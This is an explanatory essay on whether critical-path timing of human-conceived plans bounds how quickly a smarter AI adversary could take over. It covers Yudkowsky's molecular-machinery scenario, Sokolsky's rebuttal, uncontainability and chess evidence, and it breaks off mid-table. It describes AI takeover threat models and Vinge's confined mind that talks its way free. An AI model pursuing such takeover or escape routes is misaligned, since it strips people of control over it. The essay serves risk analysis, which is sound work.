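# Whether timing the plans humans can conceive puts a bound on a smarter adversary

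## What a critical-path estimate of an opponent's plan shows

In writing on AI safety, an AI takeover is an event in which an AI system, or several acting together, gains so much control over the world's resources and institutions that people can no longer stop it from pursuing its aims. In some versions everybody dies, and in others people survive without any say in what happens next. The danger depends partly on how long a takeover would take, because nearly every defence needs time. Operators have to notice that something is wrong, agree on what it is, and shut the system down or cut it off. Inspectors have a decent chance of catching a takeover that first requires ten years of factory building, but only safeguards already in place can help against one that takes a weekend.

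An analyst can estimate how long an AI system would need by writing down a plan it might follow, splitting the plan into steps, estimating how long each step takes, and adding up the times for the steps that have to follow one another. Even if the sum comes to three years, people could still have less than three years in which to react. An example with five made-up jobs shows why.

### Timing a single plan

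The critical-path method is project managers' standard way of doing this sum. Its inventors, from the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand Univac, date its beginnings to December 1956 (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, *The origins of CPM*, 1989). DuPont wanted one master plan for each large engineering project to replace the separate schedules its departments made largely without consulting one another.

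The method, as Kelley and Walker set it out in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959), starts from a diagram in which each job is an arrow and the junctions between arrows are moments when some jobs end and others may begin. No job starts until every job before it has finished. The project begins at time zero. For any later junction j, the planner takes each job that ends there, adds its duration y(i, j) to the earliest time t(i) at which it could have started, and keeps the largest sum:

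t(j) = max [ t(i) + y(i, j) ]

The largest sum is the right one because work cannot continue until the last incoming job is finished. A job is critical if the time available for it equals its duration, so any delay to it delays the whole project. The chain of critical jobs from start to finish is the critical path, and its length is the shortest time in which anyone can finish that plan.

Take an abstract project with some goal at the end of it, which needs a design, materials, contractors, a building and a deployment.

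| Job | Days | Waits for | Earliest start | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 20 | nothing | 0 | 20 |
| Materials | 30 | design | 20 | 50 |
| Contractors | 15 | design | 20 | 35 |
| Building | 40 | materials and contractors | 50 | 90 |
| Deployment | 10 | building | 90 | 100 |

The critical path runs through design, materials, building and deployment, and takes 100 days. Finding contractors is off the path and could run 15 days late without delaying the plan's completion.

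If the designer thinks so fast that the design takes almost no time, the project drops to 80 days. Making the designer even faster doesn't shorten it further, because the other steps, including 30 days for materials and 40 for building, take as long as before. People who doubt that great intelligence would speed up a takeover very much often have a calculation like this in mind, and they are right about this one plan.

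But suppose somebody points out that a suitable facility already exists and would take 25 days to buy. The purchase replaces the materials, the contractors and the building. The project now takes 20 + 25 + 10 = 55 days with the slow designer, or 35 with the fast one. The improvement came from dropping three jobs, so nobody could have predicted it by studying how quickly builders work.

Kelley and Walker's method cannot find the purchase by itself, and they did not intend it to. They separate planning, which they define as stating what activities must occur and in what order, from scheduling, which puts times on an existing plan. The diagram may help a manager compare alternatives, but someone has to supply them.

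Kelley and Walker's paper does contain a lower bound, but it applies only to a particular plan. For each job they give a "crash duration", the shortest time in which people can do that job however much money they spend. If the crash durations of the materials, the building and the deployment are 30, 40 and 10 days, nobody can carry out the construction plan in less than 80 days. That bound doesn't apply to the purchase plan, which still takes 55 days.

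### Which way the bound points

Some definitions make the lesson exact. The plan space is the set of all the sequences of action that would reach the adversary's goal, whether or not anyone has thought of them. Each plan p in it has a duration d(p), the length of its own critical path. The shortest possible time, written T*, is the duration of the fastest plan in the whole plan space:

T* = min d(p), over every p in the plan space

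The conceived plans are the part of the plan space that human analysts have described or could describe. The fastest of them can't be faster than the fastest plan in the whole space, which takes T*. So the fastest conceived plan takes at least T*, and nobody can tell from the schedule alone whether it takes longer.

A timed plan gives an upper bound on T*, because the adversary can complete that plan within that time. An analyst who has thought only of construction knows that T* is at most 100 days. Once a colleague mentions the purchase, both know that it is at most 55, although T* itself has not changed. Each further plan they think of can only lower the bound or leave it where it is.

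A lower bound on T* is a time that no plan can beat. To claim one, the analyst has to say something true of every plan in the plan space, including those nobody has listed. Timing ten plans instead of one still gives only an upper bound, the shortest of the ten times.

Even the upper bound holds only if the plan would work. If no owner will sell the facility, the purchase was never in the plan space, and the analysts' estimate returns to 100 days. If the owner will sell but the facility needs 30 days of refitting that the analysts forgot, the plan takes 85 days. An estimate can be too short because the analysts omitted a step, or too long because they included one the adversary could have skipped.

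Showing that a proposed fast plan would fail removes an upper bound on T*, but critics in debates about fast scenarios can easily mistake it for evidence that the adversary needs a long time. Without the purchase plan, the best remaining upper bound is 100 days, which is no reason to think the adversary needs that long. If a critic also refutes the construction plan, the analysts know less about T* than before and have neither an upper nor a lower bound.

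*Ten Best Practices*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines the critical path as the path of longest duration through the activities, and adds that it determines the programme's "earliest completion date". This is the earliest date for a programme whose owner has already chosen the plan and intends to follow it, not a lower bound on when anyone could reach the goal. According to GAO's *Best Practice 6*, finding the critical path relies on capturing all the activities, putting them in the proper order, updating the schedule accurately and assigning resources where they are limited. A programme office can check those things because it hands out the work, but an analyst who imagines an opponent's plan has only the list of activities he made up, and gets no progress reports.

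A survey of plans is still useful evidence. If many able people have searched hard for a plan faster than 55 days and found none, that is some reason to think that T* isn't far below 55. How strong a reason depends on how their search compares with the opponent's, which is why it matters that a smarter opponent may have plans they cannot conceive.

### Yudkowsky's "lower-bound model"

Two June 2022 posts on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk and other topics, make a good running example because both writers talk about minimums but mean opposite things.

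Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer, has argued for many years that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In *AGI ruin* (2022), he sketches how this might happen. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what human minds can do. In his scenario, an AI system with internet access gets unwitting people and commercial suppliers to make a first piece of molecular machinery, which leads to machines that copy themselves, spread unnoticed and then kill everybody at once.

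Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would do it. The lower bound is on capability. If a human writer can think of a way, then a much more capable system has at least that way open to it, and perhaps a better one that the writer missed. A more capable opponent needs less time, so a lower bound on its capability gives an upper bound on T*, how long it must take.

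Yudkowsky's scenario also gives an upper bound without a number. He writes that everyone dies "within the same second", but that second is only the final strike, and he doesn't say how long the preparation takes. The scenario therefore implies only that T* is no longer than the whole plan takes. If the plan would not work, it isn't in the plan space and sets no bound. People dispute on technical grounds whether it would work, mostly over how much an AI system could design without experiments. Still, the argument is modest in form, since it needs only one working plan, which need not be the one an AI system would choose.

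### Sokolsky's thirty years

About a week later, Nikita Sokolsky replied with *Contra EY* (2022). He splits Yudkowsky's scenario into four engineering steps: two design steps, adapting the design to what suppliers can make, and carrying out the plan. He says the unstated assumption is that the AI system would complete all four without the trial and error that human inventors need.

Sokolsky next asks how long people have taken over comparable projects. This is not a critical-path estimate, because he puts no duration on any of the four steps. He starts with famously quick projects: an American jet fighter designed and built in 143 days, the aircraft *Spirit of St. Louis* in 60 days, and the first batch of Moderna's Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus. He sets these aside because each rested on decades of earlier work. Self-copying molecular machines would have no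 such base, which puts them in what he calls "Wright Brothers territory", so he turns to inventions that had little to build on.

| Invention | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Wright brothers begin work | first mass-manufactured aeroplane | 27 |
| Submarine | proof of concept, 1800 | first one able to sink a warship, 1863 | 63 |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's paper on relativity | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 40 |
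| mRNA vaccine | first synthesis, 1984 | first mass-manufactured vaccine | 36 |
| LED | experimental device | useful for commercial lighting | at least 30 |
| Digital photography | not given | overtakes film on cost and quality | about 30 |

He concludes from these that an AI system would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots for its physical work and do without people in its supply chain. He expects such a system around 2040, so the danger would arrive in the 2070s at the earliest. He writes that developing something this novel takes 30 years or more "no matter how smart the AI will be". That is a very strong lower bound on T*, since it covers every plan open to every possible mind.

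The table does not support his claim. Its shortest entry, 27 years, is already below the minimum he draws from it. The entries also start and stop at different kinds of event, as readers pointed out in the comments. One observed that some 200,000 aeroplanes had served in the First World War, about 15 years after the first flight, which nearly halves the figure for aircraft. Another asked why the submarine's development is timed until it could sink a warship. The clearest case is the bomb, which took 40 years counting from Einstein's paper but less than seven counting from the discovery of nuclear fission at the end of 1938.

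Better dates would not repair the argument, because it again treats an upper bound as a lower bound. The history of the aeroplane covers only the plan people followed, with the money and attention they happened to give it. It shows that 27 years are enough, but not that they are necessary. Every row of the table is likewise an upper bound on the shortest time for that invention, and combining upper bounds cannot produce a lower bound on the time for something else.

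Sokolsky replies to part of this. He grants that an AI system would think better than people, work around the clock and waste nothing on coordination, but says that until it has its own machines, it depends on human labour, which limits its speed. He uses the old example of the pencil, which takes loggers, miners, railways and ships to make, and argues that a system that means to outlive humanity must first replace the labour of that whole supply chain. This argument is better than the table because it covers all plans. Sokolsky identifies a step that he says every plan for the goal must contain, and if that is true and the step takes 30 years, the lower bound follows.

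The most careful support for the first half comes from a commenter called anonymousaisafety, whom Sokolsky quotes at length. The commenter writes that no factory on Earth runs entirely without people, and that even a highly automated one makes a specific set of products and needs physical changes before it can make others. An adversary that hacked the factory, bought it or persuaded its owner would still have to retool it, so the purchase plan in the 100-day example must include time for a refit. Going through the alternatives and finding the same delay in each is the right way to look for a necessary step. But the commenter's durations are nowhere near 30 years. Computer chips take about 14 to 24 weeks from raw material to finished product. The commenter has "no trouble" imagining a superintelligence that shortens this, and is unsure only whether it would take ten weeks or one. The decades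 in Sokolsky's post come from the history of inventions, and nobody in the exchange derives them by timing the steps.

An AI system might also skip much of the trial and error by simulating its designs. Sokolsky answers, again with the help of anonymousaisafety, that exact simulation of physical systems is hopelessly slow for many problems. Some commenters objected, and one of them replied that the AI system can pick designs that are easy to simulate. They may be wrong about the chemistry, as others in the thread thought, but their logic is right. T* is a minimum, so it matters very little that most routes are slow if the opponent can choose the route.

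The plans that need timing also depend on the adversary's goal, as Sokolsky more or less points out. His 30-year estimate is for an AI system that wants to survive. For one that doesn't care about its survival, he considers quicker routes, such as provoking a war between nuclear powers, and objects that some of these are "perfectly doable by humans in the present". He means this as reassurance that AI would add little to the danger, but it also implies that those routes don't need 30 years. A lower bound on the time needed to take over and survive is therefore not a lower bound on the time needed to cause destruction.

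People who expected a fast takeover did not always support their estimates any better. One commenter agreed with most of Sokolsky's complaints about magical nanotechnology but still doubted that humanity would last more than a year after the arrival of a system that could plan as well as an accountant. To support that upper bound, the commenter needed to produce a plan that works and takes less than a year. The commenter promised a detailed post and said it was about 45% written but then, according to a later reply, apparently deactivated their account.

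Defending an upper bound on T* therefore requires showing only that one plan works and how long it takes, while Sokolsky has to rule out every plan shorter than 30 years. He expects the objection that there may be plans no human could think of, and answers that physics would still constrain a mind far beyond any human one. This means that T* is greater than zero, but it doesn't show that T* is anywhere near 30 years. He took that figure from how long people needed for six inventions.

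## The objection that a smarter opponent has plans the analyst cannot conceive

Sokolsky expected critics to say that a smarter mind may have plans no human could think of. Science-fiction writers ran into the same difficulty decades earlier. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, once tried to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that nobody could write such a story. Vinge's account of the rejection opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas in mathematics and AI safety. A novelist can tell readers that a character is cleverer than himself, but he can't write down a plan cleverer than any he can think of, and an analyst imagining an opponent's plans has the same problem.

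### What makes an opponent "uncontainable"

Yudkowsky named one part of the difficulty Vingean unpredictability, after Vinge. It is our inability to predict exactly what an agent will do because it is smarter than we are. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves, and even the people who wrote the program couldn't do that.

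Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, states the same objection as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. The proof covers only precise and consistent prediction of particular actions, and Yampolskiy grants that people may still do better than chance. The proof doesn't cover limits on what a plan can achieve, or how quickly. Someone who can't predict any of Deep Blue's moves still knows that it won't deliver checkmate on its first move, because the rules of chess make that impossible.

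Cognitive uncontainability is a broader idea. Yudkowsky calls an agent uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds and "can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do". The chess rule shows that the first condition can hold without the second. A novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but can be quite sure of a few things it can't do. So even if an adversary has strategies we haven't imagined, we may still be able to identify some limits on what it can do.

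An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than us. An AI system that is less competent than a person overall may search parts of a problem that people find hard to think about, and its strategies will then surprise us without being better than ours. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things can be seen this way. Uncontainability also depends on where the agent can act. On the board, the chess program is uncontainable for the novice, but the novice knows that it won't knock the board over.

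A person who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can play it perfectly, so even a perfect opponent can only draw. But Yudkowsky warns that a program able to use its own circuits as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent is playing in the real world, which is much more complicated than tic-tac-toe.

Strong uncontainability means that we would not recognise that the winning strategy works even if somebody showed it to us. Yudkowsky imagines a person in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They could see why running cold river water over nearby surfaces might help. But a sketch of an air conditioner would give them no reason to expect it to cool anything, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects the temperature of a gas or that electricity can drive a compressor.

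Analysts checking a timing estimate may fail to think of a plan like buying an existing facility, which cut the 100-day project to 55 days, but they will accept it as soon as a colleague mentions it. More colleagues and more time would help them find plans like that, but not plans like the air conditioner, which a panel of 11th-century reviewers would reject as unworkable.

Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to us, if it is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best strategies and if its known rules give no easy absolute limits on what can happen. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich as a formal game, but it may well be when played against a human you could bribe or distract. According to *real is rich*, another entry in the same series, almost all real-world problems are rich, or could be for all we know, because so many things in the world affect one another. A player can try to win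 a real game of chess by annoying the opponent, bribing the referees, switching pieces while the opponent isn't looking, or sabotaging the cameras to make the opponent look like a cheat.

### The argument in four premises

These terms make it possible to state the objection to critical-path estimates in full.

1. The conceived plans are a small part of the plan space.
2. A more capable mind can search for plans outside that part and recognise the ones that work.
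3. Some of those plans are faster than the fastest conceived plan, and not merely more reliable.
4. The analyst has no independent way to bound how fast they are.

Therefore the time of the best conceived plan is no lower bound on T*, the shortest possible time.

If some unlisted plan is faster, the analyst's figure is wrong, even if no one ever finds the plan. The error matters in practice only if Premise 2 holds, since a fast plan does no harm if no adversary can find it. Premise 4 rules out replacing the figure with a better-founded one. If Premise 4 is false, T* may still have a useful lower bound, but that bound has to come from something other than the list of conceived plans.

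The weaker conclusion, that the analyst hasn't ruled out a faster plan, needs none of these premises. As the 100-day project showed, it holds even if the adversary is no smarter than the analyst. Yudkowsky's concepts add a reason to think there may be a gap, perhaps a large one, between the fastest conceived plan and T*.

Premise 1 is easy to defend if any variation counts as a new plan. Yampolskiy remarks that there are infinitely many paths to every desirable state of the world, and moving one step of the construction plan by an hour gives a new plan. Such variants prove nothing about speed, so the premise has to mean that analysts have missed whole kinds of plan. The list of ways to win a chess game is some evidence for that, since most people wouldn't begin with the cameras. But people wrote that list, so someone had already thought of every specific plan on it. Only the last entry, getting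 whatever winning was for "via some entirely different path", stands for things its writer hadn't thought of.

*real is rich* also puts a number on the general claim. It says we should assign at least a 1/3 probability of being uncontainable to any superintelligence whose options are more complicated than those of a machine that only reports what is provable in standard set theory. The figure was not measured, but was chosen because "almost all" and "might be" are vague. Someone who accepts it can still think that a given superintelligence is probably containable.

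### Thinking faster and thinking better

A more capable mind could think as people do but faster, or it could have thoughts no person could have. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, calls the fast kind "weak superhumanity". He asks readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He has little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters.

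Vinge's "strong superhumanity" would need more than a higher clock speed. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living. He evidently thinks it would not, although he admits that it is hard to say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and adds another form. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book, a speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice.

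Speed alone supports a good part of the objection. A mind that gets 19,000 years of thinking time a week can consider far more plans than a team of analysts with a few months, and it would probably come across something like the facility purchase. But people could find such plans too if they had the time, and would recognise them when told. A mind that is only faster would therefore find plans missing from the analysts' list, but people could in principle describe those plans. It would also have to wait for the rest of the world, just as the fast designer in the 100-day project had to wait for the builders.

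Greater numbers seem to help less than greater speed. According to the reading group's post, a person who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet about ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. Searching for plans is probably easier to divide up, since each of a thousand copies can examine a different kind of plan, but returns may still fall as the search continues. One commenter in the group, using four lists of significant advances in science and technology, calculated that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed the way people organise science. Others thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, and one who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said that each experiment had to be more complicated than the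 last. If finding plans is similar, the number of good plans won't grow in proportion to the amount of thinking.

The strong version of the objection, in which we wouldn't recognise the plan if we saw it, seems to require an adversary that thinks better than we do, not just more. The air conditioner is an odd example of this, because people in the 11th century had the same kind of brain as we do. Yampolskiy, however, quotes an argument from Arbital that this similarity strengthens the case, because if the 10th century couldn't contain the 20th when everyone was biologically the same, we should expect at least as much trouble containing a mind that really is superior.

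The air conditioner example is persuasive evidence that there are strategies we wouldn't recognise, but much weaker evidence about speed. The medieval householder lacked about nine centuries of discoveries, many of which came from experiments that took time. An adversary that starts from today's science has to make the further discoveries itself, and any experiments it needs are steps in its plan. It might skip many of them by getting a lot more out of existing data than people have. People already disagree about how much more in the dispute over Yudkowsky's molecular machinery, and the air conditioner example doesn't settle that disagreement.

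Bostrom also thinks that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, so a fast mind might design a better one and find the unrecognisable plans that way. That may well be right, but designing the better mind takes time, and that time counts toward the plan's duration unless the adversary has already designed it when the analyst starts timing.

### Surprising moves and short plans

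In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine playing a match against the chess program Stockfish 17. They couldn't predict its moves, because that would take a player at least as good as Stockfish, but they could easily predict that it would win. They expect that as AI systems acting in the real world get smarter, it becomes harder to predict exactly what they will do but easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

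This sounds paradoxical, since the result of a chess game follows from the moves. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the rules determine every possible game, but no player, including Stockfish, can trace all the consequences. A stronger player can trace more of them than you can. When Stockfish makes a move you didn't expect, you conclude that you had missed something in the position, and you lower your estimate of your chances.

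*Vingean uncertainty* makes the point more exactly with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for each legal move. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each 5%. RandomBlue then picks a move at random with those probabilities. At every turn, you are as unsure about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's from the same position. You still expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, because an odd move by Deep Blue probably means that it saw something good, while RandomBlue's odd moves are probably just bad.

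So unpredictability can't be what makes Deep Blue a dangerous opponent, because RandomBlue is just as unpredictable. It also doesn't show that Deep Blue will win quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that Stockfish will win, but not whether it will need 30 moves or 90. A program that always plays the move with the best chance of winning may choose a slow, safe win over a quick, risky one. Likewise, a surprising takeover plan might need fewer resources than the plans humans have conceived, or be harder to detect, but take longer than any of them.

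Yudkowsky's concept of instrumental efficiency is closer to a claim about time. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as instrumentally efficient relative to us if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy we can think of. If such an agent wants above all to finish soon and could carry out our 55-day plan, we should expect it to need no more than 55 days. If it chooses a plan that we estimate would take 90 days, either our plan has a flaw or its plan is faster than we estimated.

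Calling the adversary efficient is a strong claim, but it gives only another upper bound on the time it needs. An agent that takes 55 days because nothing faster exists is perfectly efficient. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares such an agent to a time machine that always outputs whichever action best achieves the agent's goal. Even that machine can choose only among possible futures, and the article cautions that the metaphor is not a good guide to the magnitude of the agent's capabilities.

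A better argument for faster unlisted plans comes from simple counting. Suppose that analysts have listed n plans and missed N others, that no two plans take the same time, and that the listed plans are a random draw from the whole. The chance that the fastest plan is on the list is then

n / (n + N)

If analysts drew 10 plans at random and missed 990, the chance that their list included the fastest plan would be 1%. Looking for fast plans raises that chance, perhaps by a lot, but nobody can say by how much without knowing something about the plans they missed.

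The formula also doesn't show how much faster the missing plan is. If all 1,000 plans contain the same 50-day step, the fastest takes at least 50 days, so a list whose best plan takes 55 days overestimates the minimum by at most five days. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a case that is even less promising for the adversary. If one solution is better than all the others, the others are equally good, and no feasible amount of computing would find the best one, an advanced agent may do no better than a person.

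Premise 3 is therefore an empirical claim, likely to be true for some goals and false for others. Games and mathematics offer some evidence about how often it holds, because people can compare superhuman solutions in those fields with the best human ones.

### Limits that do not come from a list

Premise 4 claims that analysts have no independent way to bound the plans they have missed. Arbital's own wording is more cautious. Strong uncontainability "may" imply, according to *Advanced agent properties*, that we can't "readily" put low upper bounds on an AI system's success. (An upper bound on success corresponds to a lower bound on time, since both say that the adversary can't do better than some figure.)

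Yudkowsky's entries also contain a counterexample, which Yampolskiy quotes among the arguments against unpredictability. People have observed the rules of chemistry very precisely and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents.

A lead atom has 82 protons in its nucleus and a gold atom has 79, and chemical reactions rearrange electrons without changing the number of protons. A chemist who knows this can rule out every chemical recipe for turning lead into gold, including those nobody has written down, without trying any. An alchemist who had tried 10,000 recipes and failed would have had some evidence that it was impossible, but only the kind of evidence that a list of slow plans gives about T*.

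The same example shows that such a limit may cover little. The limit rules out one method of making gold, but physicists have turned lead into gold, in minute amounts, with particle accelerators, and someone who only wants to have gold can buy it. A limit on one method doesn't delay an adversary that can reach its goal by another, so the analyst still needs an argument that every plan depends on the limited step.

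Limits on prediction have the same weakness. The research group AI Impacts considers a pinball bouncing between disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 240 million, and an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than an atom, so no mind, however clever, can predict its path for more than 12 bounces. A plan that relies on predicting further than that would fail for anyone. But an adversary can choose a plan that doesn't rely on it, or nudge the ball along the way to correct errors as they appear.

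Defenders of premise 4 can reply that every age has been confident it knew the limits of what was possible. *Advanced agent properties* asks what would have happened if people in the 10th century had tried to set upper bounds on 20th-century technology. In the argument Yampolskiy quotes, the question is why we should think our generation is the first to know the true laws of the universe.

This is a good reason not to be completely certain of any limit, but it doesn't make all limits equally doubtful. A 10th-century traveller who thought nobody would ever cross France in a day was extrapolating from horses, much as Sokolsky extrapolated from the dates of six inventions. The claim about lead, by contrast, rests on a theory of atoms tested in a vast number of experiments, many of which could have contradicted it. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, accepts that predictions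 may be much less reliable in a world with dominant AI, but suggests that we can at least work on using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities.

Premise 4 is therefore false in general, but it is true of an analyst who has only a list of conceived plans. That is enough to support the conclusion, which is only about what the list can show.

### Who has to prove what

In disputes about fast takeovers, one side can easily end up saying "you cannot rule it out" while the other says "you have not shown that it exists". Both can be correct because they answer different claims.

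An analyst who says that T* is at least 55 days has the same burden of proof as Sokolsky had for his 30 years. A critic who says that a superintelligence would need only a weekend also has a burden of proof, and can't meet it by pointing out that nobody has ruled such a plan out. But a critic who says only that the 55-day limit is unproven doesn't need to produce a plan. That critic can't then treat the weekend as established, and the analyst can't go back to relying on the 55 days just because the weekend plan wouldn't work.

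Anyone who takes seriously the plans he can't imagine should also consider the obstacles he can't imagine, which could make the 55 days too short. The two don't quite cancel out, because an adversary that foresees an obstacle can switch to another plan, and a single fast plan that works is enough to lower T*.

The physicist David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, discusses the underlying question without reference to any particular adversary. He distinguishes things we can't know from things we can't even conceive of. Nobody will ever find out how many cells a particular dinosaur had, but we understand what it would mean to know. A single-celled paramecium can't even conceive of a question. Wolpert asks whether understanding reality requires ideas that are as basic as the idea of a question but that human brains can never have.

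He thinks some of reality is very probably beyond human understanding. Brains use a lot of energy, so he expects natural selection to have given us little more than the abilities our ancestors needed to survive. He also makes an "admittedly crude" statistical argument that because every other species lacks the abilities needed to understand reality in full, ours, the one species we can't assess from outside, probably lacks them too. He is also struck that all human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols, as human language does. He finds it at least as plausible that we can grasp only the part of reality that fits this form as that all of reality has it.

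If he is right, strong uncontainability is more than a gap in our present knowledge, and we might be unable to conceive of some strategies however long we studied. Even then, we wouldn't know how fast those strategies could work. People have many ideas that a paramecium can't have, but none of them lets people travel faster than light.

Both sides of the burden-of-proof dispute can find support in Wolpert's essay. He notes that some truth he can't conceive of might undo his argument, but replies that a mere possibility is not enough reason to give up a belief. Quantum mechanics allows a minute chance that a lion will appear beside you on the sofa, but physicists don't avoid sofas because of it. A defender of the 55-day figure could say the same about plans that nobody has thought of. But Wolpert also rejects the complaint that, because nobody can prove a negative, talk of the inconceivable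 is as empty as talk of ghosts. He answers that things we can't conceive of may still have large effects on things we observe.

The lion is a poor model for an unlisted plan. Physical theory implies that the lion's chance of appearing is negligible, but no comparable theory covers plans that analysts have missed. The lion would also have to appear by chance, just as RandomBlue would have to find a brilliant move by chance, whereas a capable adversary would search for fast plans and use one if it found it. That is a good reason to take the possibility of a faster plan much more seriously than the lion, although there may be no faster plan for even a very thorough search to find.

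## How far superhuman programs depart from the best human solutions

Nobody can stage takeovers to find out whether the plans people have missed are faster than the ones they know, but chess allows a similar comparison. People have studied the game for centuries, programs have outplayed the best humans since Deep Blue, and computers have worked out the exact length of the shortest win for endings with only a few pieces left. Mathematics allows a few similar comparisons. Better solutions aren't always shorter, though, and only shorter ones would lower T*.

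### AlphaZero's familiar chess

In 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess purely by playing against itself. After less than a day of training on many machines at once, it decisively beat Stockfish, the best program of the time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, use AlphaZero to argue that a superintelligence would be less alien than people fear. They still think AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on each move, won one.

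AlphaZero's chess seems surprisingly ordinary. It rediscovered centuries-old human openings. Researchers who looked inside its neural network found many human concepts, such as the balance of material, alongside a lot that they couldn't interpret. Experts could follow most of its moves, and many of the puzzling ones made sense once they had played out a few variations. Human players learned from it to push the h-pawn a little more often and to worry less about sacrificing pawns to restrict an opponent. It also lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, 19 of them as Black.

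Most importantly for timing, AlphaZero found no secret shortcut to winning. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the same in other fields. They think a superintelligence asked for a fusion power plant would start from known ways of confining plasma, run imperfect simulations and then decide which experiments to do, much as people do now but more efficiently.

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If they are right, there is no forced win from the starting position for even a perfect player to find. The lack of a shortcut in AlphaZero's games against Stockfish is therefore better evidence of how well a strong defender can hold a chess position than of how good AlphaZero is at finding shortcuts where they exist.

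Readers of the argument replied that Go looks different. In 2016 AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in their second game astonished Lee and the commentators. One reader suggested ordering games by how many strategies they allow. A perfect tic-tac-toe program does nothing that people can't do, AlphaZero's chess is mostly familiar, and the best Go programs play more strangely. The real world is richer than any of these games in Yudkowsky's sense, so it would come further along in that ordering.

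This is a sensible guess about how often a superintelligence would surprise us, although it extrapolates a long way from three games. It doesn't cover speed. AlphaGo took 211 moves to win the game with the famous move, and 186 to win the game before it.

### Playing without a queen

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also made a claim that others have since put to something like a test. They put AlphaZero's strength at about 3500 on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings, and the value of a pawn at about 200 points. Without its queen, AlphaZero should then play like someone rated about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably crush it. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score, on average and counting a draw as half a point,

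E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a gap of 1,000 points, that is 99.7%.

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers built an open-source version, Leela Chess Zero, and adapted it to play against people without one or more of its pieces. The first results fitted the prediction fairly well. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, the program performed at about 1800 without its queen in rapid games on Lichess, a chess website whose ratings run higher than those of the international federation, FIDE.

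The program then improved. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a forum thread by Restrepo (2025), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the programs on his home computers, reviewed the program's rapid games from the previous few weeks. He estimated that a player rated about 2355 by FIDE would break even against it with ten minutes for the game plus five seconds per move, or slower. He allowed that some opponents had moved too fast or resigned too early, which would make the estimate a little too high. By the Elo formula, a grandmaster rated 2500 would score about 70% against an opponent rated 2355, a comfortable advantage but far below 99.7%.

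The value assigned to the queen might explain part of the error. Kaufman now puts it at about eight f-pawns, while the original calculation implied ten. At 200 points a pawn, the lower value would still put AlphaZero at only 1900.

Leela's results depend heavily on how much time the human has. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world. Nakamura drew a match of bullet games (roughly one minute per player) when Leela played without its queen, but lost 14–2 in blitz when it was missing only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers slow games against club players and masters, with prize money to encourage serious play. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up a knight.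 The table compares some of these results with two from Restrepo's thread.

| Leela's handicap | Human's time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 5 minutes + 3 seconds a move | Levy Rozman, international master | Human won 3–2 |
| Queen | 3 minutes | Jaan Ehlvest, grandmaster | Leela won 3–1 |
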